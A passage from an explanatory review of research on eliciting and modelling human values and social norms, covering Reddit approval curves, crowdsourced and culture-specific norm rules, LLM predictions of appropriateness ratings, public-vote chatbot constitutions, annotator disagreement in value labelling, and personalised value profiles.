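The curves are plausible. In the politics subreddits, predicted approval hardly changes between formal and neutral comments but falls steeply as comments become casual. r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, favours serious and supportive comments much more than its parody, r/shittyaskscience. People also post mostly serious comments in r/askscience and mostly sarcastic ones in r/shittyaskscience, but the rewriting deliberately removes this descriptive difference from the curves.

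Park and colleagues also tested whether the curves help to predict change. Norms that a community felt strongly about but disagreed on before 2021 tended to shift more afterwards, as Jackson's theory suggests. Intensity and agreement together explained between 9% and 28% of the variation in these shifts, depending on the quality, so a moderator could use them only as a hint about which norms might shift.

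Votes are an imperfect measure of approval. A comment that divided the community, with 50 upvotes and 48 downvotes, has the same net score as one that was barely noticed, with two upvotes and no downvotes. The net score therefore loses some of the disagreement that Jackson's model is meant to show. The researchers found that every community rewards more than it punishes, but they had excluded deleted comments, which probably include many of those that members liked least.

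People checked parts of the method but not the norms it found. Three graduate students in language technology and linguistics, all familiar with the subreddits, judged which of two comments was more formal, sarcastic and so on. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.56). The classifiers matched the majority judgement 67% to 93% of the time, with the lowest rate for sarcasm in finance and the highest for humour in science. These results show that the classifiers can often recognise sarcasm, but they don't show whether r/stocks dislikes it.

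In a further check, three people per topic judged whether comments would be suitable for the subreddit, and accepted 91% of the originals and 71% of the rewritten ones. The paper mostly calls these judges experts, but in one place calls them community members. They judged single comments rather than the curves, which Park and colleagues compared with the subreddits' written rules and with earlier research. Members supplied the votes, but it is still an open question whether a regular or a moderator would recognise the curve as their own community's.

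### Rules of thumb

A simpler way to collect approval norms is to have people write them down. In this research, a "rule of thumb" is a short sentence that joins a judgement to an action, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married." The format comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection written by crowdworkers. According to *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026), the collection has 292,000 statements and reflects the norms of English speakers in North America. *NormBank* (2023), another large collection, ties its norms to particular situations.

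Such rules are easy to read and to dispute, but each one captures only a point or two on Jackson's curve. For example, "It is rude to criticise a colleague's draft" doesn't specify how much criticism is too much. A rule written by a crowdworker in Ohio also may not hold in Tehran.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, therefore asked people about their own cultures. They recruited 88 people from China, India, Iran and the United States to read Wikipedia plots of films from their country. For each film, each person wrote three to five rules that the story brought to mind and they thought their culture would accept, which produced about 400 rules per country. GPT-4 wrote rules for the same plots. Another 56 people from the four countries then rated the rules for their own culture, with five raters per rule.

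The raters found GPT-4's rules about as accurate as the human ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the two sets scored the same for India and Iran, GPT-4's scored 0.1 points higher for the United States, and the human rules scored 0.2 points higher for China. But the human rules were more specific to the culture. Some of GPT-4's accuracy came from writing rules that almost anyone would accept, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the specificity that people could add. The human rules were also more stereotypical, perhaps because people feel freer to generalise about their own group.

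When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate rules as a person from a given country would, its answers showed stereotypes. It predicted that a Chinese person would most probably disagree with "It is bad to work all of the time", but the Chinese raters moderately agreed. It predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone, but the Iranian raters' answers varied widely.

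The raters are a reasonable but not ideal source of confirmation. All had lived in the country they represented for at least five of the past 15 years, but those recruited through the platform now lived in English-speaking countries. To bring the right culture to mind, the researchers first showed them pictures of things like flags and festivals, which may also have encouraged more emblematic norms.

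### Predicting the average rating

Language models do better when the task is to predict a number. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. By coincidence, there were also 555 participants, all in the United States, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

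The researchers then asked four language models to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, five times per scenario, and averaged the answers. A model's error is the typical distance between its estimates and the real averages, and a person's error is the typical distance between their ratings and those averages.

| Model | Mean error | People with a larger error | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
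|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Rounding makes the comparison fairer, because people could give only whole numbers. The models still beat nearly everyone.

The four models also tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so combining their ratings would leave some of the errors in place. All four rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds bad, although it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four rated kissing there as too appropriate. Three rated reading in church far too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that these models' ratings reflected reading a private book during the service, while people thought of hymns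 and prayers. This is speculation, since nobody asked the raters what they had in mind.

The result is impressive, but people and models were doing different things. People rated how appropriate a behaviour seemed to them, while the models estimated people's average rating. Suppose five people rate a scenario 2 and five rate it 8. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while each person has an error of 3, even though nobody in the group gave the model's answer. If asked to describe their community, these people would say it is split, and they might well know what divides it.

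Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they report a shared norm more than a personal preference, so giving one's own rating and predicting the average are more similar tasks than they seem. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, where hardly anyone's private view differs from the public one, but less so for kissing at the movies. The researchers suggest having people predict the average too, which would show how much of the models' lead comes from the difference in tasks.

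Even a perfect estimate of the average would leave out most of Jackson's model. It gives one point on the curve but not how much people agree about that point, and it doesn't include reasons or exceptions. When people disagree, researchers can model each person's labels separately instead of averaging them. The average may be enough for an assistant that only has to avoid obvious blunders, but a newcomer to a congregation would learn more from a member who explained that everyone reads and what they read.

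### Advice on the radio

People with a social problem usually want advice on what to do rather than a number from 0 to 9. Kostiuk and colleagues used *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel of usually three guests discusses dilemmas that listeners send in. In one, a man whose wife hardly ever takes off her headphones, even when the family sits together on the sofa, asks whether he can set a limit. The researchers extracted 3,023 dilemmas from 347 episodes, with an average of eight solutions each, and recorded whether the panel recommended or advised against each solution.

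A language model received only the dilemma and the question "What should I do?", and answered in its own words. Other models broke the answer into solutions and matched them with the panel's. Two solutions match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. The researchers then calculated two scores:

stated agreement = matches with the same verdict / (model's solutions + panel's solutions)

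explicit agreement = matches with the same verdict / all matches

Suppose the panel advises the husband to say that he misses her, to agree on times without headphones and to ask the children how they feel. It also advises him against simply accepting the situation. A model recommends the first two solutions, but also recommends accepting the situation and seeing a counsellor. The panel and the model each judge four solutions. Three of these match, and the verdicts agree on two of the three. Explicit agreement is therefore 2/3 ≈ 0.67, and stated agreement is 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25.

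The final score is the average of the two. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came first with 0.568. Gemma 3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed with 0.52 each, too close to separate. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored 0.484. The order was much the same for every topic.

By the published formula, two identical lists of four solutions get a stated agreement of only 4/8 = 0.5, so even a model that repeated the panel's advice exactly would get a final score of 0.75. Unmatched solutions also lower stated agreement, which penalises long answers. Mistral Small gave shorter answers than the larger Mistral model, so part of its lead may be due to brevity rather than to better modelling of Danish norms.

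Annotators checked the individual steps and found mistakes in 4.2% of the matches and some problem in about a quarter of the extracted dilemmas. Kostiuk and colleagues did not compare the final scores with human judgements. They also did not report a score for a second panel, which would show how far two groups of Danes agree with each other. The guests include celebrities and politicians who know that the country is listening, so their advice may be more respectable than what they would do themselves or forgive in a friend. The study therefore measures what well-known Danes are willing to recommend on air.

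### Rules for chatbots from focus groups

Companies that train chatbots also need norms for how the chatbots should behave, and they often write these themselves. Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to hear from people whom such rules often overlook. They held eight online focus groups, two for each community, with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants.

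Participants reacted to examples instead of proposing abstract rules. Experts on hateful speech first listed typical themes for each community, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into making remarks on these themes. To find where people draw the line, they selected conversations that were neither clearly harmless nor clearly offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the replies were, gave their reasons and then discussed the examples for 90 minutes with a moderator.

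The researchers turned the discussions into rules and compared these with three sets of rules from AI developers. They conclude that discussing a chatbot's actual replies can bring out norms that people hold but haven't put into words. Comparing the texts shows what each set contains, but not whether participants would prefer a chatbot trained on their own rules. The method also covers only the subjects that the examples raise, in this case harmful speech about the four communities.

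Specialists on the communities reviewed the rules before the comparison, so experts did the confirming, as with the lists of values from Axies.

### A constitution by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) involved many more people and much less conversation. The project, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, builds on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a chatbot to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic's own list draws on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list instead.

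The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI because pilot participants without that knowledge had given poor answers. On Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, basing seven on Anthropic's list, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that this kind of training can't meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

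This method ranks statements by their support across groups with different opinions, whereas the moral graph in *What are human values* ranks values by how wise people judge them to be. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other.

Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members. 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree with statement X, while 86% of each agree with statement Y. X has slightly more supporters, 866 to 860, but it scores 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59, and Y scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. The study's cut-off was 0.723, so only Y would have made the public list. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

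*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring avoids this for minorities that the software recognises as a separate group, but not for those spread across both groups. If a community makes up 5% of each group and unanimously rejects a statement, the statement can still score 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The people in Bergman's focus groups could easily be in this position, which is a good reason to hold focus groups as well as a vote.

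Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's. The lists differ in form as well as origin, since Anthropic's repeats some ideas (the word "harmless" appears six times) and the public one states each idea once. The model trained on the public list showed less social bias across nine categories and matched the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in a positive way where the other model refused to answer. The reduction in bias is welcome, but participants hadn't voted on it, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model behaved as the public wanted. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models, including those from this project, follow each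 of their principles.

Even a model that tries to follow every principle has to interpret them. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues that a rule as vague as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" leaves the real decision to whoever applies it. More precise rules would prevent this, but if people voted on them, their answers would mix what they want with their guesses about each rule's effects, and most people have little experience to base those guesses on.

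*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a possible successor, Grounded Constitutional AI, which draws principles for particular contexts from the reasons people give for preferring one reply to another, and keeps the principles that best predict those preferences. It also draws general principles from statements of values and keeps the ones closest to the centre of all the statements, as a rough sign of consensus. Axies uses nearly the opposite rule, looking for the opinion farthest from everything already read. Many people are likely to find a central statement acceptable, but an unusual concern is unlikely to be selected, however strongly a few people feel about it.

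The Collective Intelligence Project has moved from whole populations to single groups. Its *Community Models* presents a prototype framework that lets any group write a constitution for an openly available model. Members can then use the chatbot to see whether their rules produce the behaviour they intended.

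## What if people disagree about which values a text expresses?

Software that detects values in posts or comments usually learns from texts that people have labelled, and these people often label the same text differently. As *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes, builders normally remove the disagreement. They take a majority vote, let an adjudicator decide, or write instructions that push annotators towards the same answer. These methods all assume that each text has one correct label.

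*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 arguments prepared for ValueEval'23, a competition in detecting values. Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered yes or no for each of 54 values, such as "be just" and "have a safe country". A program called MACE then combined their answers into "a single ground truth". MACE estimates each annotator's reliability, largely from how well their answers fit everyone else's, and gives reliable annotators more weight.

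### What merging discards

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo judge whether four posts express humility, and the majority decides. The raters and posts are invented.

| Post | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I still have a lot to learn" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Couldn't have done it without my team" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "The stars make you feel so small" | yes | no | no | no |
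| "My old car is all I need" | yes | no | no | no |

The merged labels are the same as Ben's. A model that reproduced them perfectly would match Ada on only two of the four posts. The last column also doesn't show that the raters agreed on only one post.

Ada isn't being careless, because Schwartz's idea of humility includes recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things and being satisfied with what one has, which fits both the stars and the car. But a program that scores raters' reliability by their agreement with each other would probably give her the lowest score, because it can't easily distinguish a careless rater from one who consistently holds a minority view.

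The case for merging labels is that people make mistakes, and independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Some ValueEval arguments had conclusions that mentioned a value, which confused some crowdworkers. The researchers checked 727 arguments by hand, including those for which MACE was about evenly split, and changed labels where they thought it necessary. This corrects mistakes, but it also settles real disputes in favour of the researchers' views.

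The merged label also depends on who the annotators were. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), they all had a Western background, although the dataset includes 279 arguments from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues checked these by hand, but the labels still don't show how readers who grew up with the book understand it. Builders can at least keep each annotator's labels, which *Will Annotators Disagree?* uses to identify arguments that people read differently.

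### How far 1,079 people agreed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues kept the separate ratings and tried to predict them in *Whose Values?* (2026). An earlier version appeared in November 2025 as *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*.

The researchers began with 281 people who roughly matched the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. The participants installed a browser extension that copied 265,442 posts from their feeds on X. The researchers used GPT-4o to filter out incomprehensible or indecent posts and to find more examples of rare values. Another 1,079 Americans then rated 30 randomly chosen posts each, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. A typical post had six raters.

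Raters scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the 19 Schwartz values. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and scored individual values only in the groups they had marked as present. Epstein and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between two people's 19 scores for the same post, and averaged the results. They compared people with several models in the same way.

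| A person's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| the average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| the personalised classifier | 0.334 |

People agreed little with each other, and even less with the untrained model, although they had received training and passed a short test.

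But rank correlation makes their agreement look worse than it was. Suppose two raters each give a post a single point, one for caring and the other for tolerance. They agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If both raters give 0 for everything, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave such pairs out. The branching may also have exaggerated some disagreements, because a rater who dismissed a broad group gave 0 to every value in it. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlations only to compare methods.

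Raters disagreed much more about some values than others. A rater's score differed from the other raters' average by about 1.6 points for humility and caring, but by only 0.4 for personal security. Some of the agreement on personal security is trivial, because most raters saw none. Its mean score was only about 0.6 even in posts that GPT-4o had picked out as expressing it.

### How the personalised classifier works

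The classifier has to predict how a particular person would rate a post she hasn't seen. It is given only her answers to 25 questions, each asking how strongly a certain post reflects a certain value, and no information about her age, politics or own values.

To choose the questions, Epstein and colleagues had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They subtracted each combination's average from its ratings, leaving only the differences between people. Suppose three people rate one of the posts, "getting the nice plates out for the holidays", and score it 0, 3 and 6 for hedonism. Their differences from the average are −3, 0 and +3. If they all score it 5 for tradition, the differences are 0, so asking about tradition in this post would not help tell them apart. Suppose they also score a post about a lost cat 1, 3 and 5 for stimulation,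 which gives −2, 0 and +2. The people who see more hedonism in the first post also see more stimulation in the second, so asking one of the two questions can be enough.

Principal components analysis finds such patterns across all 570 combinations. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86% of the variation between the 51 people. For each pattern, the researchers chose the combination that showed it most strongly. The system asks everyone the same questions instead of picking new posts to suit each user.

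The remaining steps are as follows:

1. The researchers took the 600 posts with the most agreement out of 1,000 that had more than six raters. They trained GPT-4o to predict the average ratings of these posts.
2. For a new post, the trained GPT-4o estimates how strongly people in general would see each value in it.
3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, combines these estimates with the user's 25 answers and predicts her rating. Each of the 19 values has its own forest.

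For example, if GPT-4o rates a post 2 for hedonism, the forest might predict a rating of 4 for someone who saw a lot of hedonism in the plates and 1 for someone who saw none.

The 25 questions use only 18 different posts, and none of the questions concerns humility, one of the most disputed values. The classifier therefore has to infer how someone sees humility from her answers about other values. Yet humility is the value for which the personalised predictions differ most from the consensus predictions.

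### What personalisation added

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that the classifier's ratings correlated 66% more strongly with a person's ratings than another person's did, but personalisation accounted for only part of this. Training GPT-4o on consensus ratings raised its correlation from 0.165 to 0.294, and adding users' own answers raised it to 0.334, a further relative gain of about 14%. Most of the improvement over the original GPT-4o therefore came from merged labels, the practice that the paper criticises. Averaging removes many individual quirks and mistakes, and the trained GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as the average of eight or more other raters did.

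The gain might also be smaller for a new user. The classifier was tested on new posts, but it had already trained on the same people's ratings of other posts. Few people will have given the same 25 answers, so the trees could partly have learned to recognise individual participants. Testing the classifier on participants left out of the training data would show how much the 25 answers help predict a new person's ratings.

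The researchers write that people "agree with" the classifier more than with other people, meaning that its predictions were closer to ratings the users had already given. This is evidence of accuracy but not of approval, because nobody showed users the predictions or asked whether they accepted them.

They also argue that the method respects privacy because it uses no sensitive personal attributes. That is narrowly true of the inputs, but several questions are about posts on Christianity, Donald Trump's supporters and the Palestinians, and a user's answers may well reveal her religion or politics.

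### Different values or a vague question?

Low agreement can mean that people see different values in the same text, or that the task is unclear and the labels contain many mistakes, and it is difficult to tell which. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "signal" when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and "noise" when it comes from things like inattention or unclear instructions. It recommends recording the signal and removing the noise by improving the task.

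Epstein and colleagues favour the view that these disagreements reflect real differences between people, and they have some evidence. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how much a person held the value predicted how much of it they saw in posts. Republicans were more likely than other participants to see humility, hedonism and several other values. Knowing 25 of a person's answers also helped to predict their other ratings, which it should not have done if the differences were pure noise.

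But people's labels can differ predictably even when they see the same things in a post. Someone who marks half the values in every post, just to be safe, is as predictable as someone who finds caring everywhere. The participants' explanations, though, suggest that some of them did read the posts differently. One post warned of a solar storm heading for Earth. A participant who saw concern for others in it wrote that it was a "great post to give others information", while another saw humility and nature because the northern lights are beautiful. In another post, an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One participant wrote, "It is about his success", while another thought it was about thanking the people who inspire us.

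The researchers rightly present these as different readings of one post, but the first reader of the storm post was judging the decision to share it, while the second was judging the storm. They might have agreed if the question had specified whether to rate what the author values or what the events bring to mind. So at least some of the disagreement could be about what the question meant, and a clearer question would remove that part without discarding anyone's perspective.

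### What repeated labels could show

Another way to tell real disagreement from noise is to have the same people rate the same posts again some weeks later. Someone with a stable minority view, like Ada, will disagree with the others in much the same way again, while someone who was guessing will rate some posts differently than she did the first time.

A standard correction for noise shows how much depends on this. If two people are equally consistent, the agreement between their underlying views is roughly

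agreement without noise ≈ agreement between people / agreement of each person with herself

Epstein and colleagues found a numerator of 0.201 for this fraction, but they report no repeat ratings from which to calculate the denominator. If people's repeat ratings correlated at 0.25, the fraction would be about 0.80, and most of the disagreement would be noise. If they correlated at 0.80, the fraction would be about 0.25, and people really would see very different values in the same text.

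The same number would help readers interpret the classifier's 0.334. If a person's earlier ratings predicted her new ones at only 0.35, the classifier would predict them nearly as well. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a related proposal by Gordon and colleagues to compare a model's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) shows that first answers can be a poor guide to stable opinions. Its annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 texts. Each agreed only moderately with her own earlier scores. The two had agreed poorly with each other at first, but their second scores correlated at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Much of their original disagreement therefore seems not to have been a settled difference of opinion.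 However, this result comes from only two people on a task other than identifying values, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second attempt anyway.

Repeat ratings can't show whether readers disagree about values or about the instructions. If one reader always judges the author's motives and another always judges the events, each will give consistent ratings. To find out why they disagree, researchers would also have to vary the instructions.

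### Clearer texts and forced choices

Annotators agree more often when they label clear texts and have to choose a single value for each. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labeled each of 1,000 short Russian texts with one of ten Schwartz values. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

The researchers had already removed many of the difficult texts. They had two language models label 43,165 candidates, and the models agreed on only 14,516 of them. From these, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. They acknowledge that this favours clear examples.

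The forced choice can also hide disagreement. Suppose one reader of the storm post gives caring 5, tolerance 4 and nature 0, while another gives caring 5, tolerance 0 and nature 4. They disagree strongly about two values, but if they may name only one, both choose caring and appear to agree. The forced choice can also exaggerate disagreement. If one reader gives caring 5 and tolerance 4, and another gives caring 4 and tolerance 5, they see almost the same thing but would choose different labels.

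The 62.4% and the 0.201 in *Whose Values?* come from different measures, languages and lists of values, so comparing them can't show how much each change helped. Epstein and colleagues' data would allow a partial test. One could take the value each person rated highest for a post and count how often two people's top values match, first for all posts and then only for those on which two language models agree.

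The annotators disagreed about more than a third of the texts, even with clear texts and a forced choice, but not every label is a reasonable reading. Chetvergov and colleagues also tested 20 language models, which matched the reference labels 68.3% of the time, and only 70.6% of the time on the 611 texts where both annotators had chosen the reference label. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism, the welfare of all people and nature, as benevolence, which concerns people one is close to. They made the reverse mistake only 2.9% of the time. The same pattern appeared in the texts on which both annotators agreed, so it seems to be an error the models share rather than a minority view worth preserving. Such errors add up when software counts labels to build a profile. Across all the models, the predicted labels overstated openness to change by about 5 percentage points and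 understated conservation by 3.

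## Do people understand the model, and do they recognise themselves in it?

Epstein and colleagues did not show their participants what the classifier had inferred about them. People who do see a model of their values may not be able to predict what it will choose, and they may not think it describes them.

### Predicting choices from a stated value

People understand a model if they can use it to predict its choices. The smallest model you could test this way is a single sentence, such as "this user cares more about avoiding harm than about correcting past mistakes". *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used sentences like this to check the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for language models.

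In one question, an invented user is choosing between two AI tools for analysing legal contracts. One tool adapts to its users and tries to minimise harm to the people involved, but may not correct its earlier mistakes. The other always works the same way and corrects its mistakes quickly. The researchers told 20 crowdworkers which value the user put first and asked which tool the user would prefer. The workers picked the tool that matched the user's value in 182 of 200 trials (91%), picked the other tool in 15 and were unsure in 3. Guessing would have given about 50%.

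So lay people can connect an abstract value with a concrete choice, at least under easy conditions. The task involved only two values, and each option was written to express one of them. Participants first worked through an example that explained why the user's preferred value made one option the reasonable choice. The users were fictional, so the "right" answer was the one the researchers had intended. Predicting the lecturer's decisions from her 19 Schwartz scores would be much harder, because several values can bear on the same email and favour different decisions.

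In another check, 21 people learned which combination of value and style each option was meant to express, and matched options to combinations correctly in 205 of 210 trials (98%). This confirms that the options were clearly written.

Working backwards from choices to values is harder, at least for language models. In the benchmark, researchers give a model up to 40 choices by a user who, for example, always prefers a formal, harm-avoiding assistant to an informal, mistake-correcting one. Either the value or the style could explain these choices. The model then has to predict whether the user would prefer an informal, harm-avoiding assistant or a formal, mistake-correcting one. Nine models available in early 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time, and 33% when the researchers told them to.

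The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so the models weren't necessarily wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting the choice that matches the value isn't always reasonable. They also didn't give people the same task, so there is no human score for comparison. But the models did well on the crowdworkers' questions, where the value was stated. That is a reason to write values down in words, which people can also read.

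### Profiles in plain language

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a person's pattern of judgement would fit into a short text. Their value profiles contain phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language" or "Discomfort with stereotyping". One language model writes the profile from some of a person's ratings. A second model, which the researchers trained, takes only the profile and a new question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer.

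They measured a prediction's error by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose someone rates a comment as toxic (the numbers are invented). A model that knows nothing about her gives that answer a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. With her earlier ratings in front of it, the model says 0.70, for a loss of 0.36. With only her profile, it says 0.65, for a loss of 0.43. The share of useful information that survives in the profile is

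share = (loss knowing nothing − loss with profile) / (loss knowing nothing − loss with ratings) = (0.69 − 0.43) / (0.69 − 0.36) ≈ 0.79

The researchers did this calculation with losses averaged over many ratings. The best profiles, written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70% of the information on each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements (where the "raters" were values, rights and duties instead of people). Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic information did, except for political opinions, where party and ideology are strong predictors.

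The 70% is a share of what can be learned from the earlier ratings, which may be only a small part of what makes people's answers differ. Still, a paragraph that takes half a minute to read lost surprisingly little of the information in those ratings.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions follow from the plain meaning of the profiles. The task is to match two predictions to the two profiles they were made for. For example, one question is whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. One profile puts the collective good before individual needs, and the other expresses a strong belief in individual liberty. The model gives "moral" a probability of 92% for one profile and 3% for the other. Matching accuracy ranged from 80% to 96% across six datasets, two of them small.

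Gemini took this test, which is close to the one the crowdworkers took. For each question, the researchers also chose the profiles whose predictions differed most. People would probably do well on such clear cases too, but the researchers didn't test this.

The people whose ratings went into the profiles never read them either. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of how well represented people feel to future work. They suggest letting people edit their profiles, because several sets of values may fit the same ratings and the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily. A profile could then predict someone's answers well but give the wrong reasons for them, and the person it describes would be best placed to notice the error.

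### A portrait drawn from casual chats

Yun, Su and Wang showed people what a language model had inferred about them. They recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through personal and professional networks, from a wide range of cultures and with occupations as different as historian and café worker. For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot whose instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. They sent an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in the PVQ-RR, a 57-item values questionnaire, and then looked at three kinds of portrait in a long interview.

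The first was a graph of the topics each person had talked about, 110 on average, sorted into areas such as work, leisure and people. Colours showed how positive the person had sounded about each topic, and clicking on a topic brought up the messages it came from. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate. One said it was striking to see herself "from not inside of my head".

Another participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would come from her job, which was only part of her life. People can easily check a graph like this because they can see the evidence with one click. But they can mostly check whether they talked about a topic, which is easier to agree on than what the topic reveals about their values.

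### Answers in the participant's name

In a harder test, a language model answered five questions as if it were the participant. Everyone got a question about wealth and another about community and individual freedom. The other three were questions the participant would use to vet a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

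| The answer was based on | Wealth | Community and freedom | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the participant's chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| the participant's questionnaire scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| the opposite of the participant's views | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These percentages are average ratings, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%. The 77% therefore means an average rating of about 4.85, not that participants accepted 77% of the answers.

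The controls make the high rating much more convincing. Participants rated answers based on random values almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so they weren't just approving anything that sounded thoughtful. The chat-based answers beat the random ones by 26 points, and the questionnaire scores alone accounted for 22 of those. One participant said "the most surprising thing" was how well an AI could do with so little information.

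The remaining four points amount to only 0.2 on the six-point scale, too small a difference to support a conclusion with 20 people. The difference may also have nothing to do with values. The chat-based answers included details such as a participant's fear of heights, and copied people's favourite phrases and filler words. The researchers asked for a single rating of content and style because people in the pilot study judged both at once. A participant could therefore give a high rating to an answer that sounded like her but expressed an opinion she didn't hold.

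Several people found the opposite answers obviously wrong, so those answers are a fairly weak control. But one participant rated both his own answer and its supposed opposite 6, and said they didn't contradict each other. A few sentences about wealth or community can evidently fit more than one set of values.

### Two charts of the same person

In the last part of the interview, participants compared charts of their 19 Schwartz values without knowing where each chart came from. In one pair, one chart came from their own questionnaire and the other from the AI's attempt to answer all 57 items for them. Fifteen people thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. If everyone had chosen at random, there would have been about a 2% chance of 15 or more picking the questionnaire chart.

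When the two charts disagree, the mistake may be in the questionnaire answers, so the five exceptions weren't necessarily fooled. One of them realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that, like other Koreans, she tended to choose answers in the middle, while the AI had chosen bolder ones for her.

The AI gave exactly the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. These figures need to be compared with chance. If two ratings were independent and every number from 1 to 6 were equally likely, they would match 17% of the time and be within one point of each other 44% of the time. But nearly everyone rates some values highly. If both ratings were random numbers from 4 to 6, they would match 33% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time.

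| | Same rating | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| AI and participant | 30.1% | 63.6% |
| Two random ratings from 1 to 6 | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| Two random ratings from 4 to 6 | 33.3% | 77.8% |

The AI did clearly better than the easier baseline but would have done worse than the harder one. Participants' real ratings fell somewhere between these extremes, so we can't tell from the percentages how well the AI modelled each person.

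A better guide is quadratic weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues report for each value. It counts large misses more heavily and takes account of how people actually used the scale:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the AI's ratings and the participants') / (the same average after pairing the ratings at random)

For self-direction in thought, the AI came within one point 74.6% of the time, among its best results on that measure, but kappa was only 0.01, so its ratings for one participant would have suited another about as well. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). It averaged about 0.25 over all 19 values, which suggests the AI learned something about individuals from their chats, but not much.

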